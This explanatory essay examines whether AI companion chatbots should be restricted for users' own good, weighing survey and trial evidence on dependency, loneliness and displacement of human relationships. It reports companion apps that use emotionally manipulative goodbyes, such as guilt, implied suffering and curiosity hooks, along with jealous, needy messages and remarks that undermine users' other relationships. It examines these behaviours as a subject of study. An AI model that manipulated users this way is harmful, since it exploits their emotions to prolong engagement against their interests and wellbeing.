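# Restricting AI companionship for the user's own good: the argument from dependency and isolation

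## AI companionship and the argument for limiting it

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that someone uses for an ongoing personal relationship, as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose. Two of the best known, Replika and Character.AI, each have millions of active users. Other people end up in the same kind of relationship with a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, which they may have first used for practical tasks.

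People disagree about whether anyone should limit AI companionship for the user's own good. The case for limits starts from the worry that some users come to depend on the chatbot, see less of other people, and end up worse off even though each conversation felt good. The case against rests on the many users who say a companion comforts them, and on the ordinary presumption that adults choose their own company. Americans lean towards the worry, but without much confidence. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) reports a June survey of US adults in which 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, 19% said they do more to help, and 27% were not sure.

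### What makes a chatbot a companion

Companionship features are design elements that let a system serve as a friend, confidant or partner. They include a persona that keeps the same name and manner across conversations, and memory, so that a user who mentions a quarrel with a sister on Monday can pick up the subject on Tuesday. Many companion products also produce expressions of affection, and some message the user first. *The Ethics of Artificial Intimacy*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, adds round-the-clock availability and the mirroring of the user's emotions and tone. It also points to plainer design choices, such as the use of voice or text and the timing of replies, which affect how intimate the exchange feels.

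People bring much of the companionship themselves, so a list of features can't determine which AI systems are companions. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) therefore define a companion as any AI system that provides companionship in use, whatever its designer intended. The system only has to seem supportive and caring to the user, and they take no position on whether it actually is.

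Defining AI companionship by use fits how these relationships tend to start. Even on Character.AI, under 12% of users in one study gave companionship as their main motive, yet just over half called their chatbot something like a friend, companion or romantic partner (Stanford HAI, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, 2026). People also slide into relationships with systems not built for companionship, sometimes through ordinary work tasks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than 100 experts helped produce.

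*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 83% of the American "companion users" it surveyed had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, while 8% had used Character.AI. A rule that covered only products sold as companions would therefore miss most of the use it was meant to limit.

### How many people use them, and why

Recent estimates range from 4% to 33%. Most of that spread probably comes from differences in the wording of the question and the age of the respondents.

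The Elon survey, from May 2026, has the broadest count for adults, at 27% of US internet users. It included anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, one of which was amusement. Of this group, two thirds had used one for amusement, about a third to discuss their feelings, 20% when lonely, and 9% for romantic chat. Those who turned to a chatbot when lonely therefore make up a little over 5% of internet-using adults. A narrower question asked a few months earlier produced a similar figure. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 4% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for companionship, and 10% said they use them for emotional support or advice. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the emotional support figure at one in five for adults under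 30.

AI companionship is more common among young people. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least three quarters of the companion users must have had one, even if every respondent without such a friendship used AI as a companion. Companion users reported more loneliness than the rest, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led people to AI, AI had affected their social lives, or something else had caused both.

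Bengio and colleagues reproduce a survey of 404 regular users of companion products, whose top reasons for continuing were fun and curiosity, ahead of passing the time, easing stress and seeking companionship. Attachment also varies. When asked how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% of companion users in Elon's survey said they would miss it a lot, and 36% said they would not miss it at all.

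So the typical user is probably not in trouble, and the argument for limits has to be an argument about some users.

### Reliance, dependency and the widower

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the terms. A man's wife died four months ago. He started using a general-purpose AI assistant to sort out her pension papers and found himself telling it about her. He has since given it a name and talks to it for two hours every night. He says these conversations are the best part of his day.

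Two hours a night is a lot, and it still settles very little. What the man certainly has is reliance, meaning regular use of a system for support. Reliance may be harmless or good; people rely on diaries, dogs and the radio. Emotional dependency is reliance that the person struggles to reduce, with distress when access is lost and other sources of support neglected. If the widower skips the chatbot whenever his sister visits, and shrugs when the service goes down, he relies on it and no more. If he has twice resolved to stop after an hour and failed, panics during an outage, and lets his sister's calls ring out, he is dependent. The hours could be identical in both versions. (Bengio and colleagues use a heavier, more clinical sense of emotional dependence, which involves craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and self-deception. Fewer people would meet it.)

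Loneliness and isolation are also distinct. Loneliness is the felt gap between the relationships a person has and those the person wants. Isolation is having little contact with other people, whether or not it feels bad. The widower may work in a busy office and still be desperately lonely for his wife, while a contented hermit is isolated without being lonely. An AI companion can make a user feel less lonely without adding any human contact, so a survey that finds users less lonely doesn't show that they are less isolated. They may even have less contact with other people than before.

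Displacement occurs when companion use causes a person to have less, or worse, human contact than they would otherwise have had. The chatbot displaces human contact if the widower would have spent those two hours ringing his sister or at a bereavement group, but not if he would have watched television alone. One of Elon's respondents, who described relying on AI for social needs, wrote, "I live a very isolated life due to my health conditions". Someone in that position may not have much human contact to displace.

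### The argument in five steps

With those terms in hand, the case for restriction goes like this.

1. Certain companionship features foster emotional dependency.
2. Dependency displaces human relationships.
3. Over time, the displacement costs the user more welfare than the companionship adds.
4. Restriction would prevent that loss without causing a greater one.
5. Imposing the restriction is permissible even if the user objects.

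Therefore, restriction is justified.

Steps 1 and 2 are empirical. Researchers could in principle settle them by varying the features and tracking how much contact users have with other people, though this is hard to do well.

Step 3 looks empirical, but it also depends on a philosophical question about what welfare is. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. If it consists only of how the person feels from moment to moment, which is called experienced welfare, then good enough mood records over enough years would settle step 3. But perhaps having real friends also makes a life go better, apart from how it feels. In that case, the widower could be losing out even on nights when he feels fine, and no mood record would show it. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about him and still disagree about step 3, because they disagree about what welfare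 is.

Restriction, in step 4, means any deliberate limit on companionship features, from a reminder after an hour to an outright ban. This step is a prediction, so it is also mostly empirical, though it depends on the measure of welfare used in step 3. It also needs a baseline. Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if people are worse off overall than they would have been without it, or than they would have been with a more responsibly designed one. These two tests can disagree. Suppose the chatbot leaves the widower better off than he would be without it, but worse off than he would be with a version that occasionally asked after his sister and suggested calling her. It harms him by the second test but not the first. Harm by the second test alone supports redesigning the product, but not removing it.

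Step 4 must also include the effects on everyone restricted. A limit that applies to all users will restrict the many who use the chatbot only for amusement, as well as housebound users for whom it is most of the company available.

Step 5 is the moral one. Limiting or overriding a person's choice, without consent, for that person's own good is paternalism. Philosophers usually distinguish soft paternalism, which allows intervention only when the choice is not sufficiently voluntary, from hard paternalism, which allows it even when the choice is. A soft paternalist who wanted to cap the widower's two hours would first have to show that grief or compulsion had made his choice insufficiently voluntary. A hard paternalist could cap them while conceding that the widower knows exactly what he is doing. Most people find soft paternalism much easier to accept, so the case for limits depends heavily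 on whether dependency makes a choice less voluntary or merely less wise.

The argument fails if any one of the five steps fails. Someone who is 80% confident of each step, given the steps before it, should be only about 33% confident that all five hold (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Readers who find each step plausible can therefore easily place too much confidence in the conclusion.

Even if the argument from dependency and isolation fails, restricting companion chatbots could still be justified for other reasons, such as protecting children or people other than the user.

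### Who would do the restricting

"Restriction is justified" leaves out who is doing it, and step 5 changes a good deal with the answer.

A developer can restrict companionship through the product's design, for example by leaving out a romantic persona or setting a nightly limit. Users who dislike this can go to a competitor, so the developer has only modest power over any one of them. Never offering a feature is also milder than withdrawing it from people who have built a relationship around it. But a firm that earns money from the widower's two hours is poorly placed to act as his guardian. Knox and colleagues list commercial incentives and optimising for engagement among the likely causes of harmful companions.

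A regulator has no such stake in the widower staying up late, and can impose the same limits on every supplier. But that means he cannot avoid them by switching apps, and if the regulator is wrong about step 4, the mistake affects the whole country. The objection from autonomy is strongest against limits of this kind.

Users can also set limits for themselves. If a widower sets his own one-hour cap, he has consented to it, so it isn't paternalistic. The difficulty comes late at night, when he wants the cap removed. Knox and colleagues illustrate this conflict with the example of giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. The problem may be present bias, which means giving what happens now extra weight over everything later, in a way the person later regrets. The usual remedy is to ask which habits have the person's reflective endorsement, meaning the person would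 approve of them after informed, calm consideration. Some users already seem to be asking this. A fifth of Elon's companion users had used AI to assess whether their use of AI was healthy or dependent, which may be reassuring or may itself be a sign of dependence.

### How much of this anyone knows

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on the psychological and social effects of AI companions "emerging" and "mixed". Some studies that Bengio and colleagues reviewed link heavy use to more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect on dependence or social health. The effects seem to vary with the user, the chatbot's design and the pattern of use.

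A mixed average could mean that companions do most people little harm and a few people a lot, or that they have little effect on anyone. The overall finding does not show which is true. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that about 0.15% of its users in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. That share is tiny, but with some 700 million weekly users, the base their calculations imply, it amounts to about a million people. Heightened attachment is not yet dependency, however, let alone loss. Step 3 is a claim about what happens to users over long periods, and Bengio and colleagues find little research that follows users for that long.

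## How companionship features create dependency

Step 1 of the argument holds that certain companionship features foster emotional dependency. The usual explanation is a loop in which a person wants company, gets an immediate reply, feels better and comes back. The chatbot holds more of the person's history after each visit, which makes it harder to replace, and eventually the person finds it painful to spend an evening without it. Each stage is plausible, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

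### The loop, stage by stage

At eleven at night, the widower doesn't want to wake his sister for the third time this week, but the chatbot answers in seconds. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *How AI Companionship Develops* that these systems are available at any hour for little or no money, and that users needn't worry about annoying them. If he thinks he has worn out his family's patience, not having to worry about being a nuisance may matter more to him than being able to talk at any hour.

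The next stage is relief, which comes from what Knox and colleagues call unconditional amiability. The system always seems to like the user, and stays warm even while it corrects a mistake or declines a request. They suspect that this lowers people's tolerance for friction with other humans. Some teenagers describe something close to this. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers. One user wrote that the chatbot supplied most of what they wanted, and that real people now found it harder to meet their expectations.

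Chatbots can also create dependency by remembering what users disclose. The widower tells the chatbot that he met his wife at a dance hall, and a week later it mentions the dance hall. People generally grow closer by telling each other things, and they often tell chatbots what they would tell nobody else. After a few months, switching to another product would mean starting again with a chatbot that knows none of this. Users can also become attached to small details of how a character writes. One user in the Reddit material wanted a changed character to go back to its old wording, emojis and excited punctuation.

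AI companions differ from human company most in how contact ends. Friends get tired, have to go home, and move to other cities. A companion has no such limits, so the user has to be the one who ends each conversation and the relationship itself. Knox and colleagues call this the absence of natural endpoints. Two other traits on their list make leaving harder. A system shows high attachment anxiety when it sends needy messages, expresses distress about time offline, or makes jealous remarks about other people. It engenders protectiveness when it seems vulnerable enough that the user feels responsible for it. They quote a Replika user who had realised that the companion's existence depended on their conversations, and who wanted to know how she could carry on without them.

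Knowing that the system is artificial doesn't reliably prevent dependency. One of the young Reddit users felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". Another woke to find the site down and had a panic attack.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their causal links are hypotheses. They have documented cases of chatbots displaying jealousy and neediness, and of users feeling guilt. They have not tested whether missing endpoints prevent emotional closure, or whether a jealous-sounding companion makes people cut back their social lives. They included a trait if their team found it plausibly harmful, and drew some of their examples from science fiction. The Reddit study shows that some people go through the whole loop, but it can't show how many, because it filtered for posts about attachment, distress and overuse. It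 also relied on a language model to infer which writers were teenagers.

Companionship features alone may not explain dependency, because people who already have an AI companion seem to bring much of that relationship to a new chatbot. Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 companion users, then had 110 of them talk once a week for four weeks to a plain, generic chatbot. From the third week, participants began to see it more as they saw their own companions. Their view of their own companion also strongly predicted their view of the generic chatbot.

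### Measuring dependency

Researchers mostly measure emotional dependency by questionnaire. For a 2025 trial, a team from MIT and OpenAI used two.

The first questionnaire, labelled "emotional dependence", has five statements that people rate from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The team adapted it from a scale about dependence on other people, which is evident in items such as "When the chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness". Another item is "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot". The second questionnaire, on "problematic use", has eleven statements, including "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success" and "I lost interest in previously enjoyable activities due to using the chatbot".

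The labels are a little misleading, because the emotional dependence items cover need and longing, while only the problematic use items cover failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep or neglected activities. A person could score high on the first scale and have no trouble stopping, or score high on the second because they use a chatbot compulsively for homework. Dependency as defined earlier would require high scores on both scales, and neither directly measures whether the person has stopped turning to friends.

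Questionnaires also don't show where ordinary reliance becomes overreliance. The line is easy to draw for factual advice, where people rely too much on a system when they accept its wrong answers, but comfort has no wrong answers in that sense. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies reliance as overreliance when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing, and sets no limit on the amount of support. That fits the two versions of the widower, whose hours of use were the same.

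They then listed 14 behaviours that might reveal overreliance in a transcript, and looked for them in 114 conversations that users of Character.AI and Replika had donated. At least one behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversations. They coded observable harm from the relationship separately, and found it in 10.5%.

The larger figure should not be read as a rate of dependency. The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, a code that included one user who asked a chatbot for stories about its life as a spy. Sharing details of one's private life also counted. The behaviours closest to dependency were rare. Users said they had no need to talk to others five times in the whole collection, and the coders recorded compulsive return once. These transcripts are poorly suited to detecting compulsive return, though, because the median chat history covered about a tenth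 of a day among participants whose files had usable timestamps.

The behaviours were also concentrated in a few conversations, with five containing about 61% of the user messages that the coders had marked. If that pattern holds more widely, researchers can learn very little from an average over all users about the people whom the argument for restriction concerns.

### What the MIT and OpenAI trial found

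The trial enrolled 2,539 American adults, of whom 981 completed it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, combining three versions of ChatGPT with three types of conversation. The versions were text, a neutral voice, and an engaging, expressive voice. Some people talked about whatever they liked, some followed personal prompts, and some followed impersonal ones, such as explaining inflation to a child. Participants were asked to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and together they exchanged over 300,000 messages with it. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

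The researchers changed their account of the results between versions of the paper. In the first version's abstract, they reported that voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users. They also reported that personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence. In the second version's abstract, they reported no significant effects from the assigned conditions. Anyone who cites the trial to show that an expressive voice protects people, or that text is the addictive medium, is relying on the first version.

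In both, people who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent and with less human contact than lighter users, whichever group they were in.

This is the most quoted result, but it is a correlation. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Heavy use may have made people dependent, but people who were becoming dependent would also have used the chatbot more. Something else, such as a break-up in the second week, could also have caused both. The researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores, which helps with differences that existed at the outset but can't remove the effect of a later break-up. To settle the matter, someone would have to randomly assign people to use a chatbot for, say, ten minutes or an hour a day, though people assigned the hour might find it a chore.

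The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Participants were on average less lonely at the end than at the start, but this could be because loneliness varies with the time of year, or because people who sign up at a low point tend to return to their usual level. The lack of a group without a chatbot matters less for step 1 than for later steps, because step 1 is about which features make dependency more likely, and comparing chatbots is a reasonable way to find out.

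The bigger problem for step 1 is that the trial barely varied the features at issue. The engaging and neutral voices differed only in a short instruction about manner. Nobody was assigned a romantic persona or a chatbot that pleaded with them to stay. So the null result against step 1 and the heavy-use correlation in its favor are both weak evidence.

### Turning the warmth up and down

A better test would vary only how much a system's behaviour encourages friendship with its user. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. Theirs shifted an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, towards what they call relationship-seeking: humour, simulated emotion, claims of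 lived experience, and signs of personal interest in the user. They made five versions of the model by adding the vector in different amounts to make it warmer, or subtracting it to make it colder and more formal. Participants couldn't easily override these settings by asking the model to behave differently.

They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or politics, and whether the model had access to earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

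The team wanted to know whether "wanting" would diverge from "liking", addiction researchers' terms for the drive to repeat an experience and the pleasure of having it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy.

In this trial, people's liking for the relationship-seeking versions fell while their wanting grew. At the first session, people rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, partly because the relationship-seeking versions had lost some of their appeal and partly because people had come to like the colder ones more. Sadness when conversations ended, the main measure of wanting, was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose faster over the month. People who had used them were also about 6 points more inclined to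 seek AI companionship in future.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their wanting and liking of the chatbot changed. For 23.0%, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern the researchers associate with dependency. In the largest group, 45.2%, both rose. The researchers estimate that one extra person will show the dependency pattern for every 23 who talk to a relationship-seeking model instead of a colder one, or for every 11 if they also use it for emotional conversations.

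This is the best available evidence for step 1, and it supports a modest version of that step. The estimate of one in 23 implies that about a fifth of the people with the colder versions also showed the pattern, so warmth can't explain most cases. Sadness rose under every version, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some of that rise may be the ordinary sadness people feel when something enjoyable is ending. Because the researchers set the timetable, the trial couldn't show whether anyone would have struggled to stay away.

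In the one test of behaviour, participants could leave immediately at the end or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% chose to say goodbye. Those who did had reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9). People were also about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one conversation, but the researchers had not randomly assigned participants to the studies.

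Compared with political conversations, emotional ones increased people's reliance on the chatbot, meaning their desire to discuss problems with it and their use of its advice, and the gap widened over the weeks. This supports the idea that disclosure deepens the bond. Participants noticed the chatbot's memory, but it had almost no effect on their attachment. Twenty short chats may be too few for a shared past to build up, or memory may matter less to the loop than proposed.

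Attachment peaked with the moderately relationship-seeking version, and the most effusive one put people off. The median model released in 2025 was a little over halfway to that peak on the same relationship-seeking scale. A regulator who looked only for extravagant affection would miss the versions people become most attached to.

### "You're leaving already?"

Attachment anxiety is the trait with the most direct experimental evidence, which comes from a study of what happens when users say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers classified the apps' replies.

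Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used some form of emotional manipulation. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, others implied that the chatbot would suffer, and others described grabbing the user by the arm. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no such replies, so a companion can be built without them.

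To see whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those who received a plain goodbye stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. Those who received a hook, in which the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. All five kinds of manipulative reply kept people longer than a plain goodbye did.

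People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. De Freitas and colleagues traced the extra engagement to curiosity in the case of the hook, and to anger in the case of the pushier replies. Many of those who kept talking were politely repeating that they had to go. (Whether this kind of pressure makes a choice less free is a separate issue, which matters for step 5.)

Still, an extra minute and a half is far from dependency. The experiments measured single sessions with strangers, and the hook worked just as well after five minutes as after 15, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a relationship. Clingy or coercive messages may even work against dependency, since people who read them in a further experiment said they would be more likely to abandon the app. The hook didn't have this effect, so a company that tested its messages for retention would probably keep it. Nobody has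 yet followed users for months to see whether being delayed every night makes it harder to leave for good.

### People depend on friends and insulin too

An obvious objection is that distress at losing something isn't enough to make depending on it bad. If it were, the safest life would be one without other people. A person with type 1 diabetes who loses access to insulin is in far worse trouble than any Replika user during an outage, and nobody thinks they should learn to manage without it. The widower depended on his wife, in the ordinary sense of the word, and her death devastated him, but that wasn't a flaw in the marriage.

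The objection is right that distress at losing something doesn't make a dependency on it bad. The comparison with insulin suggests that what matters is whether the thing keeps doing what the person needs, as insulin does. Kirk and colleagues draw a similar contrast with long human relationships, in which the early excitement also fades, but attachment deepens while the relationship continues to provide real benefits. In their trial, people felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went by, even as they grew sadder about parting from it. Wanting something more as it gives you less is a bad sign in relationships with chatbots and people alike.

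What a user gives up for the chatbot also matters. One of the young Reddit users was on the system almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. A housebound user with the same habit might be giving up only an evening of television. Namvarpour and colleagues therefore describe dependence by what becomes secondary to the chatbot as well as by how often someone uses it.

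Human relationships also tend to have a safeguard that a product may lack. A good friend is pleased when you make other friends. If a wife protested every time her husband went to see his sister, people would worry about him, even if he said he was happy. Companion chatbots can be built to encourage a user's other relationships or to discourage them. Knox and colleagues imagine one that responds to news of a night out with "Enjoy your time with friends!", and Flourish's clean record suggests that this is quite feasible.

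Finally, it matters whether the person endorses the dependency on reflection. Most people who take insulin would endorse their dependence on it, while many smokers wish they had never started. A dependency that the user endorses on reflection is at least not bad by their own standards.

These tests apply the same standard to machines as to anything else people depend on. Many marriages and some prescriptions would fail them, and many people's daily chatbot use would pass. They also show why a high score on a dependence questionnaire can't establish harm, since the widower would have scored very high for his feelings about his wife.

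The definition of emotional dependency includes the neglect of other sources of support, so anyone who counts as dependent is already relying less on other people. This doesn't establish step 2, because a dependent user may be neglecting people for reasons other than the chatbot. The widower, for example, may have stopped answering his sister's calls because they quarrelled over the funeral, and turned to the chatbot afterwards.

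## Whether AI companions displace human relationships

Step 2 of the argument is that dependency displaces human relationships. Heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial saw less of other people, but displacement is only one of at least three possible explanations. On a fourth account, rehearsal, chatbots lead people back to human company. The accounts differ on what would happen to the widower's social life if the chatbot disappeared.

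### Four accounts of companion use and human contact

Displacement is the explanation that step 2 needs. Most simply, the widower can't talk to his sister during the two hours he spends with the chatbot. The chatbot can also change what he expects of people. If it never tires of his stories, his sister may start to seem impatient, and he may ring her less even when he has a free evening. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, call a related process path dependence, meaning that earlier choices shape later ones. They argue that a good experience of emotional support from AI can make people more inclined to return to it and less inclined to turn to other people.

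AI companions' messages may help displace human relationships. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study, one user recalled that her parents hadn't supported her going to a concert. Her companion told her that her parents might not see how much the experience meant to her.

If the chatbot displaces human relationships, the widower's contact with people should fall after he starts using it and recover, at least partly, when he cuts down. He could regain the lost time within days, but changed expectations might take months to fade.

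According to the compensation hypothesis, isolation leads people to use AI companions, rather than the reverse. They turn to a chatbot because they already have few people to talk to, so taking it away would leave them with the same few contacts and less comfort.

Alternatively, a common cause such as depression may produce both isolation and heavy chatbot use. A depressed man may stop answering calls because talking feels like work, and turn to a chatbot because using it takes so little effort. Treating his depression might help him reconnect with friends and reduce his chatbot use, but restricting the chatbot would not improve his social life.

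If chatbots let people rehearse, human contact should rise with use, because a shy person who practises a difficult conversation with a chatbot may then manage it with a friend. Rehearsal can't explain why heavy users spend less time with people, but it could offset displacement and so hide it in an average.

An AI companion could compensate for someone's isolation and also displace their remaining relationships. Stanford HAI describes a possible vicious circle in which people with few ties turn to a companion, see even less of others as a result, and end up lonelier. Evidence that isolated people seek out AI companions therefore doesn't rule out displacement.

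### A year on Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much of that use was for companionship, and how readily people disclosed personal things to the chatbots. The intensity scale combined daily hours with statements about routine and attachment, such as being sorry if the chatbots were no longer available, so it comes a little closer to measuring dependency than hours alone would.

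In the follow-up survey, people also reported how much time per day they had spent with others in person over the past week. Both surveys measured well-being with six statements about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, belonging and support.

To test for displacement they used a path model, a set of linked regressions that estimates how strongly each item in a proposed chain goes with the next. Here the chain runs from chatbot use to in-person time to well-being. The estimates are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people are spread around the average. People one standard deviation above average in intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each extra standard deviation of in-person time went with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being, after adjustment for well-being a year earlier. The two figures multiply to give the size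 of the whole route:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The result is statistically significant but very small. One standard deviation on the well-being scale is about 1.4 points out of seven, so the predicted loss is around 0.03 of a point for a user one standard deviation above average in intensity, and about twice that for a user two standard deviations above. The results for companionship use and self-disclosure were almost the same. Being a man (−0.22) was a stronger predictor of less in-person time than intensive chatbot use was. A few people could still have large losses despite the small average.

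Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that lower in-person contact mainly explained the link between sustained use and lower well-being, but their figures don't really support "mainly". A direct link of −0.06 between intensity and well-being remains after adjustment for in-person time, and it is more than twice the size of the indirect link through in-person time. The direct link was not statistically significant in the full sample, but that doesn't mean it was zero. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, it was −0.11 and significant. So if intensive use does lower well-being, lost time with people may be the smaller part of the reason.

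A bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues measured in-person time only at follow-up, so they can't tell whether anyone's contact had fallen. Someone who always had 20 minutes of company a day would look the same as someone who had dropped from three hours to 20 minutes. They also didn't adjust for how people had felt a year earlier when they estimated the link between chatbot use and in-person time. Compensation or depression could therefore produce the −0.17 association without any displacement. Folk and Dunn's 12-month survey examines both whether chatbot use leads to loneliness and whether loneliness leads to chatbot use, but people can become lonelier without seeing others less.

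Sixty-three per cent of the original participants were missing from the follow-up, mostly because they were no longer active on the recruitment platform. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start were less likely to return, as were people with higher well-being. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't fully account for differences they didn't measure. The answers were also self-reported, and a person who feels lonely may remember less company than they had. A question about in-person time also leaves out phone calls, which may be most of a housebound person's social life.

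### Users with few people to confide in

The same group's earlier survey asked 1,131 Character.AI users how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that people with fewer such ties were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. The likelihood was about three percentage points higher for each standard deviation decrease in network size. People with fewer ties also disclosed more to chatbots. Both findings are consistent with people using chatbots to compensate for a lack of close ties. But single people were slightly less likely than people in relationships to give companionship as their main reason, which is harder to explain this way.

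If isolated people are using chatbots to compensate for a lack of human contact, it isn't clear that this works. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign that this gap differed for people with small social networks.

They did find that close ties made less difference to well-being among the most intensive users, and read this as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits people get from friends. But the same estimate means that intensive use went with higher well-being, most strongly among people with few ties. In the model, that link is 0.36 for someone one standard deviation below average in network size and 0.14 for someone one standard deviation above. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if AI companions successfully compensated for a lack of close ties. Stanford HAI's summary gives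 the opposite impression, that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks.

These findings come from one survey at one time, so they can't show what caused what. They also fit poorly with the follow-up study, in which intensive use was associated with slightly lower well-being. The two analyses adjusted for different things, and a link whose direction depends on the adjustments is weak support for step 2.

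### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Random assignment addresses the problem that people who choose to use a companion may already differ from those who don't. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They used daily screenshots to check compliance, and 155 people finished the study.

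The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, a measure that includes satisfaction with friends and having support in a crisis. They also gave similar answers when asked whether the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. Participants with more signs of psychological vulnerability reported no greater effects than the rest.

The one difference was that, after one week and after two, the Replika group scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of desire to connect, though the gap had gone by day 21. This might be the beginning of rehearsal, with the chatbot making people want more company. But the scale measures whether people want or need someone to talk to, support, or company "right now", and people might also score higher because the chatbot had left them feeling lonelier.

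The trial is good evidence that a few minutes a day with Replika does not quickly damage an ordinary person's social life, but it is much weaker evidence about the widower. Participants who kept to the minimum spent about three and a half hours with the chatbot over the whole study, and he would exceed that in two evenings. The researchers had also asked participants not to disclose sensitive information, for security reasons, and disclosure is supposed to help deepen the bond.

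Randomisation removes the differences between people who seek out a companion and people who don't, but it also gives the companion to many people who never wanted one. Four weeks after the trial, only 22% of those who answered a follow-up survey had kept using Replika at all, compared with 62% for the word games. Few participants seem to have grown attached, so the trial could show little about how attachment affects friendships.

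The trial was also too small to reliably detect modest effects. With groups of 78 and 77 people, it had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations but would probably have missed one of 0.17. Its null result is therefore compatible with the Character.AI findings.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe an earlier five-week study in which 89 people were encouraged to talk to a chatbot about personal matters every day, while 60 others used AI as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and came to like spending time with other people more. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial ended the month socialising slightly less than at the start, though that trial had no group without a chatbot.

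### Replika users before and after

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied people who had chosen a companion for themselves. They compared what 1,984 Replika users wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They matched these users with similar Reddit users who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants, or about no AI at all.

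The team used software trained to recognise posts resembling those in forums about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The share of posts it flagged as lonely rose by about half a percentage point more among Replika users than in the comparison groups. Signs of depression and suicidal thoughts also rose more, as did language about relationships.

Comparing people with their own past is better than comparing different people at one moment, but people may start using a companion when their lives are already getting worse. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a Finnish computing institute's account of the research, reports that interviewees often said they had turned to companions during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. If someone's partner left in March and they joined a Replika forum in April, the following year would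 probably have been lonelier with or without Replika. Yuan and colleagues accept that they can't establish true causality.

A further difficulty for step 2 is that loneliness isn't the same as isolation, and Reddit posts don't show how often users saw their friends. The team's closest measure was how often users replied to others compared with how often they started posts. This ratio fell relative to the chatbot and voice-assistant groups, but not relative to people who hadn't posted about any AI.

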